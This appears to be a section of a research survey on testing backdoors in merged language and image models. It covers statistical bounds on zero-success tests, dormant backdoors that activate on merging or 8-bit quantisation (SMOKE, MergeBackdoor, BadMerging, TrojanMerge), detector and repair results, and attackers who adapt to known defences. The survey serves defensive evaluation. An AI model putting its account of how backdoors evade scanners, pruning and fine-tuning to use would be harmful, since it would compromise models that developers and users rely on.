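Suppose a tester adds a known trigger to 200 inputs and the attack never succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 200 inputs, the limit is 1.5%. Chen, Chen and colleagues report success rates in multiples of 1/120, so each of their 0% results probably comes from 120 requests and has a limit of 2.5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 inputs.

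Many classifiers have an attack success rate (ASR) well above zero even without a backdoor, so the tester has to compare two rates. Suppose the clean merge has an ASR of 10% and the suspect merge 15%, each measured on a separate set of 200 inputs. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points, so the gap could be chance. With 2,000 inputs each, the margin is about 2 points and the gap is clearly real. Running both merges on the same inputs usually makes the comparison more precise.

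None of this applies to any other trigger. If the attacker chose a two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible triggers, and testing a million of them would cover 0.04%. Testing one trigger on more inputs does not increase that coverage.

Rehearsals have the same limitation. If a tester plants 20 different backdoors, tries each on 200 inputs and sees no successes, they have tested 4,000 inputs but only 20 attacks. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar backdoors that would survive is therefore 14%. That bound also assumes that the attacker's backdoor is drawn at random from the kinds the tester planted, but a competent attacker would deliberately choose a different kind.

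### Testing both the ingredients and the result

Testing the ingredients can easily miss a backdoor that merging activates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, report that before merging, each malicious model in their MergeBackdoor attack has normal accuracy and an attack success rate no higher than random guessing. Their recommended defence is to check the merged model.

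Both the ingredients and the merged model need testing. Testing the ingredients can reveal a plainly broken model and shows which source to reject. It may also find a backdoor that the current merging coefficient suppresses but a later merge would bring back.

Some attacks on merged models need no trigger. *TrojanMerge*, the method in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), is designed to undermine the merged model's safety training directly. The paper criticises earlier attacks for relying on triggers that detectors can recognise. If the merged model answers ordinary harmful requests, a standard safety test should reveal it, and developers have no good reason to skip this test because it is the easiest to run.

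The test should also use the version people will run. Converting the Llama-based SMOKE model to 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, activated its backdoor without any merging. The compressed model answered 91.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72.5% without it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested two detectors on their models before and after merging. BEAT appends an incoming request to a harmful probe and measures how much the model's answer to the probe changes. ConfGuard looks for runs of words to which the model assigns unusually high probability. The table gives, in percent, BEAT's AUROC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) and ConfGuard's F1 score, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms.

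| Base model | BEAT, malicious model | BEAT, merged model | ConfGuard, malicious model | ConfGuard, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 94.4 | 0 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.4 | 96.3 | 0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 51.1 | 100 | 0 | 87.4 |

The detectors fail before merging because the backdoor is still dormant, so there is no unusual behaviour to detect. Their success after merging is encouraging, but both were tested on requests containing the real trigger. They could therefore protect a deployed model when an attacker uses the trigger, but a developer could not use them to find the backdoor beforehand.

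ConfGuard's scores are also less impressive than they look, because a detector that flagged every request would have an F1 score of 66.7% if half of the test requests contained the trigger.

### Repair before or after the merge

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested pruning, fine-tuning and CROW as repairs on SMOKE, using Qwen 3.5 9B with one coding model as the merge partner. Pruning zeroed the 10% of weights closest to zero in each layer, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than the model's useful skills do. Fine-tuning used 200 examples of safe behaviour. CROW briefly trained the model on 100 general and 100 safety examples. It perturbs the input in a worst-case direction and trains the internal activations to stay consistent from one layer to the next, which is meant to break the link between a trigger and the harmful answer.

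The table gives the ASR of the final merged model with the trigger, in percent.

| Repair | Before merging: task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | After merging: task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Pruning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 81.7 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| CROW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.2 | 0 |

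Pruning and CROW worked best on the malicious model before the merge. Fine-tuning at that stage activated the dormant backdoor. The malicious model answered 95.8% of triggered requests even before it was merged, and the merged model inherited the backdoor. Fine-tuning before the merge also damaged ordinary safety. Without the trigger, the merged model answered 8.3% of harmful requests under task arithmetic, 32.5% under DARE and 63.3% under TIES. After the merge, fine-tuning was the only repair that helped with all three merge methods.

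According to the geometric explanation of SMOKE, training on safe answers can activate a backdoor because the malicious model sits close to the boundary between safe and unsafe weights, and even a well-meant change can push it across. It is hard to predict which changes will do this. Another round of fine-tuning, on 1,000 instruction-following examples at a tenth of the learning rate, did not activate the Llama version's backdoor.

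These results come from one malicious model and one partner, and Chen, Chen and colleagues call their study of repair preliminary. They report only success rates for the repaired models, so any loss of coding ability is unknown. For now, a developer who merges outside language models could reasonably prune them or apply CROW first, but should not assume that fine-tuning a suspect model makes it safer.

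### Detection and repair against BadMerging

The same kinds of tool did much worse against BadMerging. Zhang, Chi and colleagues ran two scanners on the merged models and on the malicious models alone. Neural Cleanse works backwards to find a trigger for each class and reports a backdoor if one trigger is an outlier, with an anomaly index above 2. MM-BD finds the largest margin by which each class's score can be made to exceed the others, compares these margins across classes, and reports a backdoor if the p-value is below 0.05.

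Neither scanner detected any of the backdoored models. The merges with a BadMerging model had anomaly indices between 0.89 and 1.78, and those without one had 0.89 and 1.48. MM-BD's p-values for the backdoored merges were between 0.34 and 0.71. The test favoured the scanners, because the researchers ran them on the task that the attack targeted, which a real defender would not know.

One possible reason is that BadMerging exploits weaknesses in the base model. If every class in a clean CLIP model already has a small patch that imitates it, the attacker's class need not stand out. Zhang, Chi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

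They also tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that matter little for ordinary inputs. On the malicious model before merging, pruning until accuracy fell below 50% lowered the ASR by only 0.5 points for CIFAR-100 and 1 point for ImageNet. On the merged model, the ASR fell by about 11 points for CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points for ImageNet. Pruning removed SMOKE's backdoor at a setting that zeroed a tenth of the weights, but left BadMerging's almost intact even after badly damaging the model's accuracy. The methods and models differ, but the contrast also fits the attacks' designs, since SMOKE works only if its weights stay near a boundary and BadMerging is designed to work across a wide range of coefficients.

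The last defence, Scale-Up, filters inputs at run time by comparing the model's outputs on altered versions of each image. With a threshold that rejected about 10% of clean images, it missed between 27% and 61% of the triggered ones, and 43.5% on average. Zhang, Chi and colleagues conclude that it is ineffective. That is true of the filter used alone, but it would still stop more than half of the attempts on average, though rejecting so many clean images would be a heavy burden on ordinary users.

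Such a filter might be more useful after another defence. If a merge leaves an ASR of 30% and the filter misses 40% of triggered images, the combined rate is 12%, provided that the two fail independently. If the filter misses all the images on which the backdoor still works, the rate stays at 30%. Defences can also interfere with one another, as happened with the fine-tuned SMOKE model, so a developer who combines them has to test the whole sequence in the order they will use it.

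### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attack designed for merging in general is not yet a test of how a particular defence holds up once attackers have studied it. A convincing evaluation should also include:

- **An attacker who knows the algorithm** and trains the backdoor to avoid it, including any fixed pattern, probe or corrective vector that the defender has published.
- **Colluding sources**, such as separately trained models with the same trigger, or models whose backdoors reinforce each other.
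- **Backdoors activated by merging**, with one malicious source and with several.

An attack can become much stronger when the attacker knows a defence's algorithm. Zhu and colleagues adapted BadMerging to attack their own defence, LFPM, and the adapted version did more damage to other defences. It raised the ASR after SAU from 63.0% to 99.2%, and after IBVS from 64.2% to 80.1%. The second result is a further reason to doubt Pawlak and colleagues' claim that IBVS works against entirely unknown threats. An attack designed against IBVS instead of LFPM might raise its ASR further.

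A test can also be too easy if the attacker behaves differently from the other participants. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies participants who repeatedly exchange small trained adapters. In its main experiments, the attacker discards every adapter it receives, because merging them would dilute its backdoor. Another experiment uses an attacker that screens and merges adapters like everyone else, which makes it harder to recognise. The proposed defence, CHORUS, evaluates each adapter by its behaviour on specially written prompts instead of comparing it with the others. It did no worse against this attacker than against the one in the main experiments.

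Tests with several malicious models do not always involve collusion. Zhu and colleagues tested two independent attackers with different target tasks, so neither helped the other. Two models with the same trigger would be a harder test.

The next table gives the ASR after each defence, in percent. The settings differ too much to rank the defences. "Unclear" marks a test whose result is too uncertain to report.

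| Defence | Attacker who prepares for it | Several malicious sources | Backdoor activated by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.2 with ten image models | 31.9–62.2 when models shared backdoors | 91.7 with two models, 0 with six |
| Module switching | 21.3 or 57.5, depending on the new pattern | 20.5–55.7 when models shared backdoors | Unclear |
| Guided substitution | Unclear | 100 when the partner had the same trigger | Unclear |
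| Defense-Aware Merging | Unclear | 64.5 with two, 34.0 with four, not colluding | Unclear |
| DiffSafeMerge | 0 against one adapted attack | 0 with two, different targets | Unclear |
| IBVS | 80.1, though the attack targeted LFPM | 42.9 with two, not colluding | Unclear |
| LFPM | 2.4 | 5.3 with two, not colluding | Not among its experiments |

Plain averaging is the only merge method with a clear result against a backdoor that merging activates. Inspecting each source model separately might find nothing, because the backdoor is not active until the merge. Defences that work on the merged model, such as LFPM, would at least have an active backdoor to correct. Researchers can test both kinds of defence without building a new attack, because Wang and colleagues have released their trained MergeBackdoor models and the code to merge and evaluate them.
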